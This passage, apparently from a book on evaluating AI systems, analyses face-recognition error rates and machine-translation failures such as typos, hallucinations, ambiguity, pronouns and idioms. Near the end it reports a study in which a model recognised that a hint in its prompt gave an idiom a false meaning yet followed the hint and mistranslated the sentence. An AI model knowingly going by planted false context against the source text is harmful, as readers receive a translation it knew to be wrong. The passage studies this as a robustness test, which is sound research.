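The second calculation divides by alerts. Its result is over 4,000 times as large, and it is equally correct.

The first figure is the chance that the cameras will flag a shopper by mistake on one pass. It is close to the false positive identification rate, since almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist. The second is the chance that a person the system has flagged is the wrong one. An officer who has heard only the first figure might treat an alert as practically certain, when about one in 26 was wrong.

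As with the casino alerts in Reno, the share of wrong alerts also depends on how many people on the watchlist turn up. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,554 of 2,632 alerts (97%) were wrong. Few people on the watchlist may have come, or the system may have been much worse, and the share of wrong alerts isn't enough to tell which.

Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* reports that the Australian trial scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, of which nine (3.1%) were wrong. The rate of wrong alerts per scan, 0.00065%, is specific to this watchlist. By the laboratory's scaling rule, a list ten times as long would have produced about 90 wrong alerts from the same crowds. Somebody who passes the van every day on the way to work is scanned each time, so their risk of a wrong alert over the whole trial is higher than the rate for a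 single scan.

Bill Rowlings of the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia proposes a third denominator, the 122 people arrested. In Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), he argues that the error rate will be known only when the courts have dealt with their cases, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. This confuses conviction with correct identification, since a court can acquit someone whom the cameras identified correctly. His figure would be some evidence of whether the arrests were worthwhile, but little evidence of how well the software works.

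None of these rates measures how serious an error is. A false alert counts the same whatever happens to the person identified. The Western Australian police commissioner says all nine wrong alerts ended in a conversation and none in an arrest. In London, the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

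### People the cameras should have recognised

Police statistics leave out wanted people who walk past without an alert, because nobody knows they were there. Essex Police reported 383,356 scans with 61 alerts and one false match. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports this as 99.9997% accuracy. In a later experiment by the University of Cambridge, paid actors on a watchlist walked past the force's cameras. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of them.

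Both results can be true. Accuracy per face is almost useless for judging a system that looks for people who are so rare in the crowd. If the system recognised half of the wanted people who passed, its 60 correct alerts imply that it missed about 58 others. With those misses and the one false alert counted as errors, its accuracy would still be 99.98%. A system that never raised an alert would score 99.97%, because it would be wrong only about the roughly 118 wanted people.

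The same uncertainty applies in Western Australia, where 283 alerts were correct. The system there missed about 35 people if it recognised 89% of those on its watchlist, and about 275 if it recognised 50.7%. Both rates come from Corsight's software rather than NEC's, so they only illustrate the range. Some of the people on such lists are missing or at risk of harming themselves, and a miss can be worse for them than a false alert is for a shopper.

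At the same threshold, the laboratory measured a recognition rate of 89% for Corsight and the Cambridge researchers measured 50.7%. The laboratory's test conditions were favourable. The volunteers didn't have to look at the camera, but staff told them not to look down at their phones as they approached it. Their watchlist portraits were taken the same day, whereas a real custody photograph may be years old. All five days were sunny, though the recognition rate still varied from 84% to 93% between days. The laboratory also chose not to study people who hide their faces, as some wanted people presumably do. Any of these conditions could explain part of the gap, as could differences in software version or camera position.

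Essex Police had paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The force's 99.9997% figure could not have revealed that the system missed half of the people it should have identified. The researchers found this only because they knew exactly who was walking past the cameras.

Retrospective searches have the same problem, because an empty result doesn't show whether the person was in the database. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) cites figures that Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained from the force. In the year to March 2025, the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them, 2,126 with face recognition software and the rest through people. Neville sees this as a reason to spend more on staff. But the figures don't include how many images the software searched, so they can't show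 how many of those people it missed. The force could find out by running the software on the images that its staff identified and counting how often it returns the right name.

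## Experiments that alter the source text

Researchers can rarely tell what caused a mistranslation that reaches a court or a newspaper. When Facebook's software turned a morning greeting into a threat, for example, readers could only guess that it had dropped a letter. Researchers can test such guesses with a perturbation, a small controlled change to the source text. They translate the text with and without the change and compare the results. If everything else stays the same, the change must have caused any difference. But the altered texts are artificial, and people may rarely type anything like them.

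### Typing errors in early neural systems

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added errors to transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, then had several neural systems translate them into English. They used four kinds of artificial error: swapping two neighboring letters ("noise" became "nosie"), scrambling all but the first and last letters ("nisoe"), scrambling the whole word ("iones"), and replacing one letter with its neighbor on the keyboard ("noide"). They also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. They substituted these wherever the collection contained a mistake for a word in the test, which altered between 40% and 51% of the words.

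BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. Nematus, a popular translation toolkit at the time, had a BLEU score of 34.2 on the clean German text. Its score fell to 10.7 with real mistakes, 3.4 with swapped letters and 0.6 with keyboard typos. Google Translate fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on German with real mistakes. Accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell-checker for each mistake raised its score to 25.0. In Czech, the spell-checker made the translations slightly worse, because it often had many possible word endings to choose from.

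Tokenization partly explains these failures. A common word like "noise" is usually a single token, and the model has learned its embedding from many sentences. The misspelling "nosie" may split into pieces such as "nos" and "ie", whose embeddings the model learned from unrelated words. But one system that processed each letter separately also failed, and its score fell from 30.0 to 3.0 with keyboard typos. The lack of misspelled words in the training texts probably mattered at least as much as tokenization.

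Training on misspelled text helped, but only with the kind of mistake used in training. A German model trained on scrambled words scored 33.6 on scrambled words and 3.0 on keyboard typos. A model trained on keyboard typos scored 33.3 on typos and 1.2 on scrambled words. A third model, trained on a mix of scrambled words, typos and real mistakes, scored about 30 or more on every kind. But its score on real mistakes overstates how well it handles them, because the mistakes in the training and test texts came from the same list.

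Karpukhin and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). Training on artificial mistakes alone recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to real mistakes. The same training made no significant difference on a collection of Reddit posts, which contain plenty of slang but few spelling mistakes (about 2% of the English words, by one estimate). Text with 40% of its words wrong is a useful stress test, but it isn't typical even of careless writing.

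### Typing errors in newer models

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, repeated the experiment with larger models. They swapped, dropped or doubled letters, or made keyboard typos, in 10% to 100% of the words. They scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the source text and a reference translation. They used these scores to estimate how many points each system would lose if every word contained an error. The table shows their results for English to French.

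| System | Score on clean text | Swapped letters | Dropped letters | Doubled letters | Keyboard typos |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

OPUS is a small model trained for one language pair. NLLB is a translation model for about 200 languages, Tower is a large language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. The four translate clean text almost equally well, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown how differently they handle errors.

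The losses are estimates from a straight line, so they can be scaled down to a realistic number of typos. If 2% of the words contain a keyboard typo, OPUS loses about 1.5 points and GPT-3.5 less than 0.2. These are averages, so a loss of 1.5 points could mean that every translation is slightly worse, or that one sentence in fifty loses 75 points because the typo is in an important word.

It isn't clear why the newer models do better. The developers of the three models whose training is public did nothing specifically to make them tolerate errors. Size and the number of languages don't fully explain the difference either. Peters and Martins tested two multilingual models of about the same size, NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters and M2M with 1.2 billion. Swapped letters lowered M2M's translation quality nearly as much as OPUS's, but lowered NLLB's much less. The effect also varies by language.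 Swapping letters in every word lowered GPT-3.5's score by about 6 points from French to English but by 21 points from Korean to English.

As the number of errors in the French text grew, NLLB's and GPT-3.5's translations became less accurate, but their English stayed fluent. A 2018 system often produced gibberish from badly typed text, so readers could at least tell that something was wrong.

Social media posts are a more realistic test, but they differ from ordinary test sentences in many ways besides spelling. To separate these effects, Peters and Martins translated posts in both their original form and a version cleaned up by hand. About 7% of the words in the original English posts were nonstandard. When OPUS translated the posts from English to German, the estimated quality was 6.5 points lower for the originals than for the cleaned versions. With GPT-3.5, it was 1.2 points lower. Software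 estimated these scores without reference translations, so they are less certain than the scores in the table.

Automatic correction before translation helps a weak model much more than a strong one. When at least half the words contained artificial errors, a neural spelling corrector improved OPUS's translations by more than 40 points, but it made GPT-3.5's slightly worse. On the Reddit posts, the same corrector improved 29% of Tower's translations and worsened 35%. The corrector's developers had trained it on other kinds of text, and it may have changed slang that the writer intended.

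In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six large language models on tasks other than translation, such as reading comprehension and judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They removed apostrophes or accents from French questions, or added keyboard typos. In the more heavily altered versions, which changed about 5% to 10% of the words, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. The models' probabilities for their answers also became less reliable, and larger models were not consistently better in this respect. A model with 14 billion parameters answered one arithmetic question correctly with several accents removed, but chose a wrong answer when one more was removed.

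These questions had a fixed list of answers, so a model could misread part of a sentence and still choose correctly, whereas a translation has to preserve the meaning of the whole sentence. The small losses suggest that everyday typos are no longer a major problem for such models in French, but they don't show how often a typo changes the meaning of a translation.

### When a system corrects too much

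Suppose someone types "The meeting is no in Berlin", dropping the last letter of either "now" or "not". A system that tolerates typos well will probably choose one of these words and return a fluent German sentence, which has a good chance of meaning the opposite of what the writer intended. An older system might have translated "no" literally, and the strange result would have made the reader ask what the writer meant.

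*Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) describes a related problem with word order. The researchers rearranged the words of source sentences in several ways and compared the models' output with both a translation of the original sentence, which a model would produce if it ignored the rearrangement, and a translation that kept the rearranged order. In every language tested, the models leaned toward the translation of the original sentence. They were most likely to do so when only the small grammatical words had moved, and least likely when the whole sentence was reversed or had a mirrored structure.

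For a traveller with a garbled message, the first behavior is usually better. For a teacher who wants to see what mistakes a pupil made, or a court that needs a witness's confused statement exactly as the witness wrote it, it removes the relevant information. The researchers suggest that one can regard such a repaired translation as a hallucination, since the sentence it translates is not the one in front of the model. That stretches the term somewhat, but a single score for tolerance can't distinguish a helpful correction from an unwanted one. (Whether tolerance of errors is a sign of understanding is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

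### Errors in the prompt

A large language model receives a prompt, such as "Translate this from German to English", along with the source text. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, put errors in the prompt and left the source text unchanged. They imitated random typos, clumsy phrasing, casual phrasing and the spelling of language learners. They tested six models on 500 texts in each of three language pairs.

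Spelling errors lowered the scores most, while clumsy phrasing did little harm and sometimes helped. The choice among four correctly spelled prompts affected the scores more than most realistic errors did. Much of the loss came from the models more often adding text the user had not asked for, such as "here is your translation", a repetition of the source text or an explanation of word choices. A person can ignore these additions, but automatic scoring counts them as errors. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

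The researchers also replaced so many letters that the instructions became illegible. One prompt began "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Some models asked for clarification or treated the text as a code to break, but they often produced a valid translation anyway. The source text and the names of the two languages were still legible, which made the task fairly obvious. A person given a German paragraph with the words "German" and "English" above it would probably also guess that they were meant to translate it.

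The same result would be much less likely if the errors were in the source text. The model can infer what a garbled instruction leaves out from the rest of the input, but a garbled source text may have lost information that exists nowhere else. The number of changed letters is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless one also knows where they are.

Correctly spelled prompts can also produce unwanted text. In *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) counted explanations and passages in the wrong language in the output of 12 models. When the prompt contained only the language names and the source text, software flagged such text in 97% of the translations by one of Google's Gemma models. This fell to 3% when the prompt told the model to output only the translation. With that instruction, most of the other models also had rates of 3% to 4%. Since the software looked for words such as "explanation",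 some of the flagged outputs may be ordinary translations that contained those words.

The Gemma result shows how much one sentence in the prompt can change a measured failure rate. It is also relevant to hallucination, because some researchers count output in the wrong language as hallucination.

### How a translation becomes detached from its source

Belinkov and Bisk gave three research systems a German version of a well-known joke text that scrambles the inner letters of each word. A native German speaker who didn't know the joke translated it easily. The first system, Nematus, copied most of the scrambled words into its English output, where any reader would notice them. The second wrote that Cambridge was "one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten" and then repeated the phrase. The third produced a long sentence about "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit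 of recycling", although neither oil nor recycling appears in the German text.

The last two outputs are hallucinations. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace research on them to Lee and colleagues in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*. In 2018, Lee and colleagues induced hallucinations by making small changes to the source text, such as adding spelling errors. In such an experiment, the model should first translate the clean sentence acceptably. If a tiny change then produces output about something else entirely, the model could handle the sentence but was close to failing. Later work, including a 2021 study by Raunak and colleagues, also examined hallucinations in response to clean text. Some repeat the same words, while others are fluent but unrelated to the source.

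A translation model chooses each word from the source text and the words it has already written, which helps to explain both kinds of failure. Normally the source text determines most of the content, and the earlier words help to make the sentence grammatical. If the model can extract little from the source text, the next word depends mainly on the words already written. After "one of the most", English usage makes "important" likely, regardless of the German text. Each new word then makes similar text more likely to follow. A phrase can also make its own repetition likely, and the model may then get stuck repeating it.

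An extreme case is a repeated nonsense word, such as the syllable "bu" entered twenty times and labeled as Somali. The source text contains almost no information, but the decoder still has to choose a first word, then a second. If the system has learned mostly from complete sentences, it will tend to produce one. Its training data may also contain garbled passages that software paired with the wrong translations, and from these the model can learn to produce unrelated text when the input is strange. A large language model can instead reply that the text makes no sense, although it won't always do so.

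### Rare languages

Guerreiro and colleagues measured hallucination across many languages in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023). They tested the M2M-100 family of translation models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, as well as general language models. The models hallucinated mostly in language pairs with little training data and when translating out of English. In some translation directions, the hallucination rate was well above 10%.

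Translation from a rare language can fail because the model extracts too little from the source text. That can't be the whole reason when the source is English, which these models handle well. The problem may then be in the decoder, which was trained on few sentences in the target language and may fall back on the ones it learned best. The direction of translation also affects whether users can catch errors. Someone who reads English may notice that a translation from a rare language makes no sense in context, but an English speaker writing to a Khmer speaker can't check the result.

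Guerreiro and colleagues also found that switching to a different kind of model when the first one fails can substantially improve the translation. If hallucinations came only from the source sentence, the second model would usually fail too, so this suggests that many of them depend on gaps in one model's training. A translation service still has to detect the failure before it can switch.

More recent evidence on rare languages concerns general translation quality. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, compared 15 models on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 texts for each. Most of the large language models did noticeably worse from Arabic to Hebrew, from English to Tamil and from Khmer to English. The researchers wanted to know whether this was because the models had seen little of these languages, but most developers don't publish the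 composition of their training data. They therefore counted how much of a model's vocabulary each language uses. In one of the Qwen models, for example, 3,000 Arabic texts used 2,469 different tokens out of 151,669, or

2,469 / 151,669 ≈ 1.6%

Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had especially low shares in nearly every model. In all but one model, the share correlated with translation quality at about 0.5 to 0.7.

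This is consistent with a lack of training data, but the share is an imperfect measure of how much data the model had. A language with a small alphabet whose words split into short pieces will use few distinct tokens even if the model was trained on a lot of it. Translation also tended to be worse between languages with very different grammar, so scarce data isn't the only factor. A low quality score can mean either a clumsy translation or an invented one, so these results show where hallucination is more likely but not how often it happens.

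### The report of 33% to 60%

*AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (Voss, November 2026) reported that large language models hallucinate in translation "at rates between 33% and nearly 60%". Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* had earlier described the same research as a warning that even the best models hallucinate frequently. The figures come from Wu and colleagues' tests of 17 models and don't describe ordinary use.

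Wu and colleagues had four models translate about 4 million English sentences, each into one of 11 other languages, which produced about 16 million translations. Three other language models checked these for hallucinations. Professional linguists then reviewed and classified the translations that at least two of the three had flagged, and confirmed 5,435 hallucinations. The researchers gave the source texts of these hallucinations to the 17 models and counted how many hallucinated. The test therefore included only sentences that had already caused at least one model to hallucinate.

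Testing a model on sentences selected because they are likely to make it fail can't show how often it fails in everyday use. As an extreme example, suppose a model hallucinates on one sentence in 3,000 and always gives the same output for the same input. If testers rerun only the sentences on which it failed, it will hallucinate on 100% of them, even though the model is no worse than before.

The first stage gives a better idea of the scale:

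5,435 / 16,280,000 ≈ 0.03%

or about one confirmed hallucination per 3,000 translations, roughly a thousandth of the lowest rate in the headline. This isn't an everyday rate either. The judges may have missed many hallucinations, and the sentences came from research collections rather than from users. All 11 target languages also have plenty of training data, so the rate for rare languages is probably higher. Even among these languages the counts differed greatly, from 51 for Chinese to 1,025 for Portuguese, although the researchers had started with the same number of sentences for each.

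The definition of failure also matters, because Wu and colleagues count any output that departs from the instruction or the source, including text left in English and text in the wrong language. In one example, a model asked to translate "Small arms" and two dates into Japanese wrote Chinese instead. Users will usually notice such an error. They are less likely to notice an invented detail, as when a model translating a sentence about buying a television box added that the buyer had got it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Output in the wrong language made up 69% of GPT-4o-mini's failures in the collection, whereas 69% of Qwen3-Max's were invented additions.

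In the final test, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest failure rate, 33.2%, closely followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Most models stayed below 58%, but one small translation model reached 84%, which is outside the headline range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were also two of the three judges that selected the failures. If they also judged the final test, as the description suggests, they may have scored output like their own too leniently, which could skew the ranking.

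The test is still useful for comparing models on difficult sentences, unlike older test sets, which collected sentences that earlier systems had failed on. Wu and colleagues found that leading models hardly ever hallucinated on those sets, because newer models have different weaknesses. The new test will presumably become outdated in the same way, so a low hallucination rate on it in a few years would not prove that hallucination had become rare.

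To measure how often machine translation hallucinates in everyday use, bilingual people would have to check a random sample of the translations that users request. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking on a large scale is possible. Professional translators marked the hallucinated passages in its collection of 350,959 samples from 38 language pairs. The collection is mainly meant to help researchers build and compare hallucination detectors. The share of hallucinations in any such collection applies to ordinary use only if its texts resemble what people translate.

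### Metamorphic tests

All the scores so far need a reference translation, or a human or another model to judge the output. A metamorphic test needs none of these. It changes a source sentence in a way that leaves it correct, then checks only whether the translations of the original and changed sentences are consistent. *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021) found that even extremely minor changes to correct sentences could make the translations unstable, and that the errors followed recurring patterns.

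In structure-invariant testing, which He, Meister and Su applied to Google Translate and Bing in 2020, the tester replaces one word with another of the same grammatical type. The two translations should then have the same structure. Take these English sentences:

1. The nurse closed the window.
2. The nurse closed the bottle.

Suppose a system translates the first into German as "Die Krankenschwester schloss das Fenster", which is correct. It translates the second as "Die Flasche der Krankenschwester schloss", or "The nurse's bottle closed". (The error is invented.) Software that analyses grammar finds a subject, a verb and an object in the first translation. In the second it finds a subject, a verb and a possessive, but no object. One simple measure of the difference adds up how much the two translations differ in the number of each grammatical part:

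|1 − 0| for objects + |0 − 1| for possessives = 2

A correct second translation, "Die Krankenschwester schloss die Flasche", would have differed from the first by 0. The test flags the pair, and a German speaker reads both sentences to see which is wrong.

A correct translation can still produce a mismatch. "The nurse closed the account" can become "Die Krankenschwester löste das Konto auf", which is good German. But part of the verb, "auf", goes at the end of the sentence, so the translation differs from the first by 1. If the tester flags every difference, this pair is a false alarm. If the tester flags only differences of 2 or more, this pair passes, but so do some real errors. Setting a threshold in face recognition involves a similar tradeoff.

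Another metamorphic test relies on referential transparency, the idea that a phrase should keep its meaning when it appears in a longer text. The tester translates "the old bridge" alone, then "They painted the old bridge", and checks whether the German words for the phrase are the same in both. This can catch errors that leave the sentence structure intact, such as translating "bridge" as "tower", but it can also raise false alarms. In German, "the old tower" is *der alte Turm* as the subject of a sentence but *den alten Turm* as its object, so software that checks for identical words will wrongly report an error. The translation of an ambiguous phrase such as "the bat" can also correctly change when the longer sentence makes its meaning clear.

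Both tests miss errors that occur consistently. In the Kansas traffic stop, Google Translate apparently turned "Can I search the car?" into a question about looking for the car. If a tester replaces "car" with "house", a system with the same fault will produce "¿Puedo buscar la casa?" The two Spanish sentences have the same structure and use the same verb, so the test detects no error.

A count of errors from a metamorphic test also can't be treated as an error rate, because it depends on how many variants the tester makes of each sentence, which words they replace and how large a difference they flag. Results from 2020 also apply to systems that Google has since begun to replace, but repeating the test takes little human effort because a person needs to read only the flagged pairs. With a large language model, the tester should first translate the unchanged sentence several times, because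 some services choose among likely words at random and may translate the same text differently each time.

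## Test sets for ambiguity and missing context in translation

A challenge set can catch the consistent errors that metamorphic tests miss, because its builders know the correct answer in advance. They collect or write sentences that share one difficulty, such as an ambiguous word, and check only the part of the translation that depends on it.

Such errors barely affect ordinary translation scores. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) compared an English-to-German system that translated each sentence alone with one that also received the sentence before it. On the paper's test sentences, the second system's BLEU score was only slightly higher, at 20.1 compared with 19.4. But it gave the correct pronoun the highest probability in 60% of cases, compared with 44% for the first system. A wrong pronoun is a single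 word, so it changes few of the word sequences that BLEU counts.

A translation system can choose the wrong sense of a word because it fails to use the context or because the context is missing. "He poured a shot of whiskey" makes clear what kind of shot it is, so a system that writes the Italian word for a gunshot has made the first kind of error. *Qualitative Analysis of Google Translate across 108 Languages*, a chapter of the online book *Teach You Backwards*, gives an example of missing context. In an emergency room, "How many shots did you take?" could be about injections, drinks, bullets or photographs. A system that receives only this question has to guess, and a wrong guess is weak evidence of how well it uses context. Most challenge sets test for the first kind of error, because scoring is easiest when there is one right answer.

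### Words with several senses

The whiskey sentence comes from DiBiMT, a challenge set for ambiguous English words. Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues (2022), in *DIBIMT*, took about 600 short example sentences from two dictionaries. For each sentence, professional translators listed good and bad translations of the ambiguous word in five languages. The good Italian words for "shot" include *goccio* (a drop) and *bicchierino* (a small glass), and the bad ones include *sparo* (a gunshot) and *iniezione* (an injection). Software then looks for these words in a system's translation and calculates

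accuracy = good / (good + bad)

Translations that contain no listed word don't count. DeepL, a commercial translation service, had an average accuracy of 60.7%, and Google Translate had 20.1%.

Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2025) extended the set to 667 sentences and eight languages in a follow-up with the same short title, *DIBIMT*, and added large language models to the systems tested. At first, about half of Google's translations contained no listed word, so annotators read unclassified translations from seven of the systems and added the missing words to the lists. The table shows how much this changed the results, in percent.

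| System | Accuracy with the first lists | Accuracy with the longer lists | Unclassified with the longer lists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 48.7 | 71.1 | 25.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 45.4 | 69.8 | 36.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.4 | 67.3 | 27.9 |
| DeepL | 40.1 | 65.7 | 15.3 |
| Google Translate | 33.9 | 56.9 | 15.6 |
| OPUS | 20.9 | 36.0 | 26.4 |

Google's accuracy rose by about 37 points between the two papers, and the longer lists account for 23 of them. Google may also have improved its system, but the sentences and languages changed too, so the two papers can't show by how much.

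GPT-4's 71% is based on only the roughly three quarters of its translations that were classified. If all the unclassified ones were wrong, GPT-4 would have translated about 53% of the words correctly, and if they were all right, about 78%. More of GPT-4's translations stayed unclassified than Google's or DeepL's, possibly because the annotators did not read its output when they extended the lists.

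None of these figures is an error rate for everyday text. The ambiguous words in the set have more than ten meanings on average, and the meaning in the test sentence is typically about the fifth most common. Averaged over all systems, accuracy was about 35 points lower for meanings ranked ninth or below than for a word's most common meaning. When a system chose a wrong meaning, it was a more common one than the right one about three times in four. Google's Dutch translation of "The pitcher delivered the ball", for example, used *afleveren*, a verb for delivering goods. The words "pitcher" and "ball" should have ruled that out. (Bar-Hillel's famous sentence "the box was in the pen" also depends on a rare meaning.)

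Some of the sentences would confuse people too. In "Bark the roof of a hut", the verb means to cover with bark, but ChatGPT's Italian translation was about peeling the bark off. Few English speakers use the verb this way, so this mistake matters less than one about whiskey.

The better systems coped relatively well with words that have many meanings, but rare meanings lowered the accuracy of strong and weak systems by similar amounts. To improve accuracy, *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests training a model further on ambiguous sentences, or adding examples of the word used in the same sense to the prompt. To pick such examples, a service would first have to work out which sense the writer meant, which is the original problem. GPT-4's translations in the table date from November 2023, so current models may well do better.

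### Pronouns that refer to an earlier sentence

Müller and colleagues built ContraPro, a test set of 12,000 examples from film subtitles in which "it" refers to a noun. The right German word (*er*, *sie* or *es*) depends on the German noun's gender. In one example, somebody mentions a bat, and the next sentence is "It could get tangled in your hair." *Fledermaus* is feminine, so the German sentence has to begin with *Sie*. ContraPro pairs the correct translation with two wrong ones that begin with *Er* and *Es*.

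The system doesn't have to translate anything in this test. It computes a probability for each of the three German sentences, and its answer counts as correct if

p(Sie… | source, context) > p(Er… | source, context)

p(Sie… | source, context) > p(Es… | source, context)

Testers can run this on thousands of examples without a human judge. But a system can rank these three sentences correctly and still write something else when it translates freely. The systems that use German context also receive a correct translation of the previous sentence, but in practice they would have to use their own.

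The system without context was right in 85% of the cases that needed *es*, 31% of those that needed *sie* and 17% of those that needed *er*. It mostly guessed *es*, the most common of the three in its training data. That guess does badly on ContraPro, which contains 4,000 cases of each pronoun. Weighting the three results by how often "it" corresponded to each pronoun in the training texts gives an accuracy of about 67% instead of 44%. (This is a rough figure, because the training counts include uses of "it" that refer to nothing, as in "it is raining".)

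In 2,400 examples, the noun is in the same sentence as the pronoun, so the system had the information it needed, but it was right in only 57% of them. A transformer that also translated one sentence at a time was right in 70%.

Accuracy rose to 67% when the noun was more than three sentences back, even though the system's input never included it. This happened because *es* is correct in 331 of those 442 examples, or 75%, so a program that always answered *es* would have done better than the system.

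A system may translate better with added context without using that context properly. *Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models could be insensitive to whether the context was relevant. A better test changes the context so that the correct translation changes too.

DiscEvalMT, a small English–French challenge set, tests whether a translation system uses context. In one example, somebody says it has been a while since they last went to the river, then adds, "It feels great to finally see it." If the French version of the first sentence calls the river *la rivière*, the second needs the feminine pronoun *la*. If it says *le fleuve*, the second needs *le*. The English is identical in both cases, so a system that ignores the French context and always gives the same answer will be right exactly half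 the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) gave 12 language models the two possible French sentences and asked them to choose. GPT-4o was right 90% of the time with a simple prompt and 97% when told to reason in steps. The best earlier systems had reached about 83%. NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, reached 64%, but the researchers had to score it differently, by comparing its own translation with the two options.

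The 97% score should be read with some caution. The prompt told the model to find what the pronoun referred to in the first sentence, which ordinary users wouldn't think to do. A similar instruction lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 94% to 88%. The final test also had only 100 examples. GPT-4o scored 88% with the same reasoning prompt on the other 100 examples, which the researchers used to develop their prompts.

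The researchers also had the models write the translations themselves, and the best reached COMET scores of about 92%. COMET scores the whole sentence, so this figure is not the share of pronouns the models got right. Still, the results suggest that the better language models can often use an earlier sentence when they receive it. Ataee and colleagues also cite Karpinska and Iyyer, who found that language models translate literary texts better in whole paragraphs than sentence by sentence.

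### Gender that the text leaves open or makes clear

The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", so "O bir doktor" means that somebody is a doctor but doesn't specify the doctor's gender. A system that translates it as "He is a doctor" adds a fact that isn't in the source text, even if the doctor is a man.

WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer introduced in 2019, tests the opposite case, in which the source indicates the gender. One of its English sentences is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." "Her" can't refer to the nurse, because that would require "herself", so the doctor is presumably a woman and a Spanish translation should say *la doctora*. Software finds the word for the doctor in the translation and checks its gender. The commercial and academic systems in the original test did better when a person's gender matched the stereotype for their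 job.

A system that always makes doctors male will translate the sentence correctly when it says "help him". Testers can check whether the system uses the pronoun by comparing the translations of the "help him" and "help her" versions. If both contain *el doctor*, the system has ignored the only word that indicates the doctor's gender. Testers can't make the same comparison with "O bir doktor", because the Turkish pronoun has no masculine or feminine form.

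### Idioms

A system that translates word by word can mistranslate an idiom that every native speaker understands. The Finnish phrase *kankkulan kaivoon* literally means "to Kankkula's well", but Finns use it for something that has gone to waste. The surrounding sentence may hint at this meaning, but a translator mostly has to know the phrase already. An idiom that was rare in the training data is therefore an atypical input.

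*Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on idioms in ten translation directions, with 200 examples for each. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded how well each translation conveyed the idiom's meaning, giving 3 points for a perfect rendering, 2 for a partial one, 1 for a translation that missed the meaning (usually a literal one) and 0 for the opposite meaning. On a sample of Finnish idioms, these grades correlated at 0.92 with the average grades of three linguists. The correlation for COMET, a general quality score, was only 0.42, so such scores are a poor guide to whether a translation conveys an idiom's meaning.

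Without help, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 2.4 points on French idioms, 2.2 on Japanese and 1.6 on Hindi. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, a much smaller model, averaged 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8. When the prompt included the idiom's correct meaning, Claude's Hindi score rose to 2.6, close to its French score of 2.7 with the same help. Claude's low Hindi score therefore seems to come mostly from not knowing the idioms, rather than from trouble with the rest of the sentence.

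Automatically looking up idioms and adding their definitions to the prompt is therefore attractive but risky, because a lookup can return the wrong entry or a literal translation. Giving Claude only a literal translation lowered its scores in all three languages, for example to 1.2 in Hindi.

### A false definition that a model noticed and followed

Sun and colleagues also deliberately gave the models false definitions. In one test, the source text was "J'ai la chair de poule, Andie." The idiom means "I have goosebumps", but the prompt contained a hint that it meant "to feel indifferent". The model wrote in its reasoning that the hint conflicted with the actual meaning. It then wrote that the user had told it to use the hint, and translated the sentence as "I feel indifferent, Andie."

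The problem extended beyond one sentence. When Claude was given definitions meant to be the opposite of the idioms' real meanings, its average score fell from 2.4 to 1.2 on French idioms and from 1.6 to 0.8 on Hindi ones. Another language model had written these false definitions, and software that checked the French ones classed only 70% as real contradictions, so stricter opposites might have lowered the scores further.

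The researchers counted how often a hint about an idiom's meaning added something to the translation that was missing without the hint. For Claude on French idioms, this happened in 68% of cases when the hint gave the opposite meaning and 51% when it gave the correct one. Claude's translations often included the correct meaning without a hint, which left a correct hint nothing to add, so the gap doesn't show that false hints influenced Claude more.

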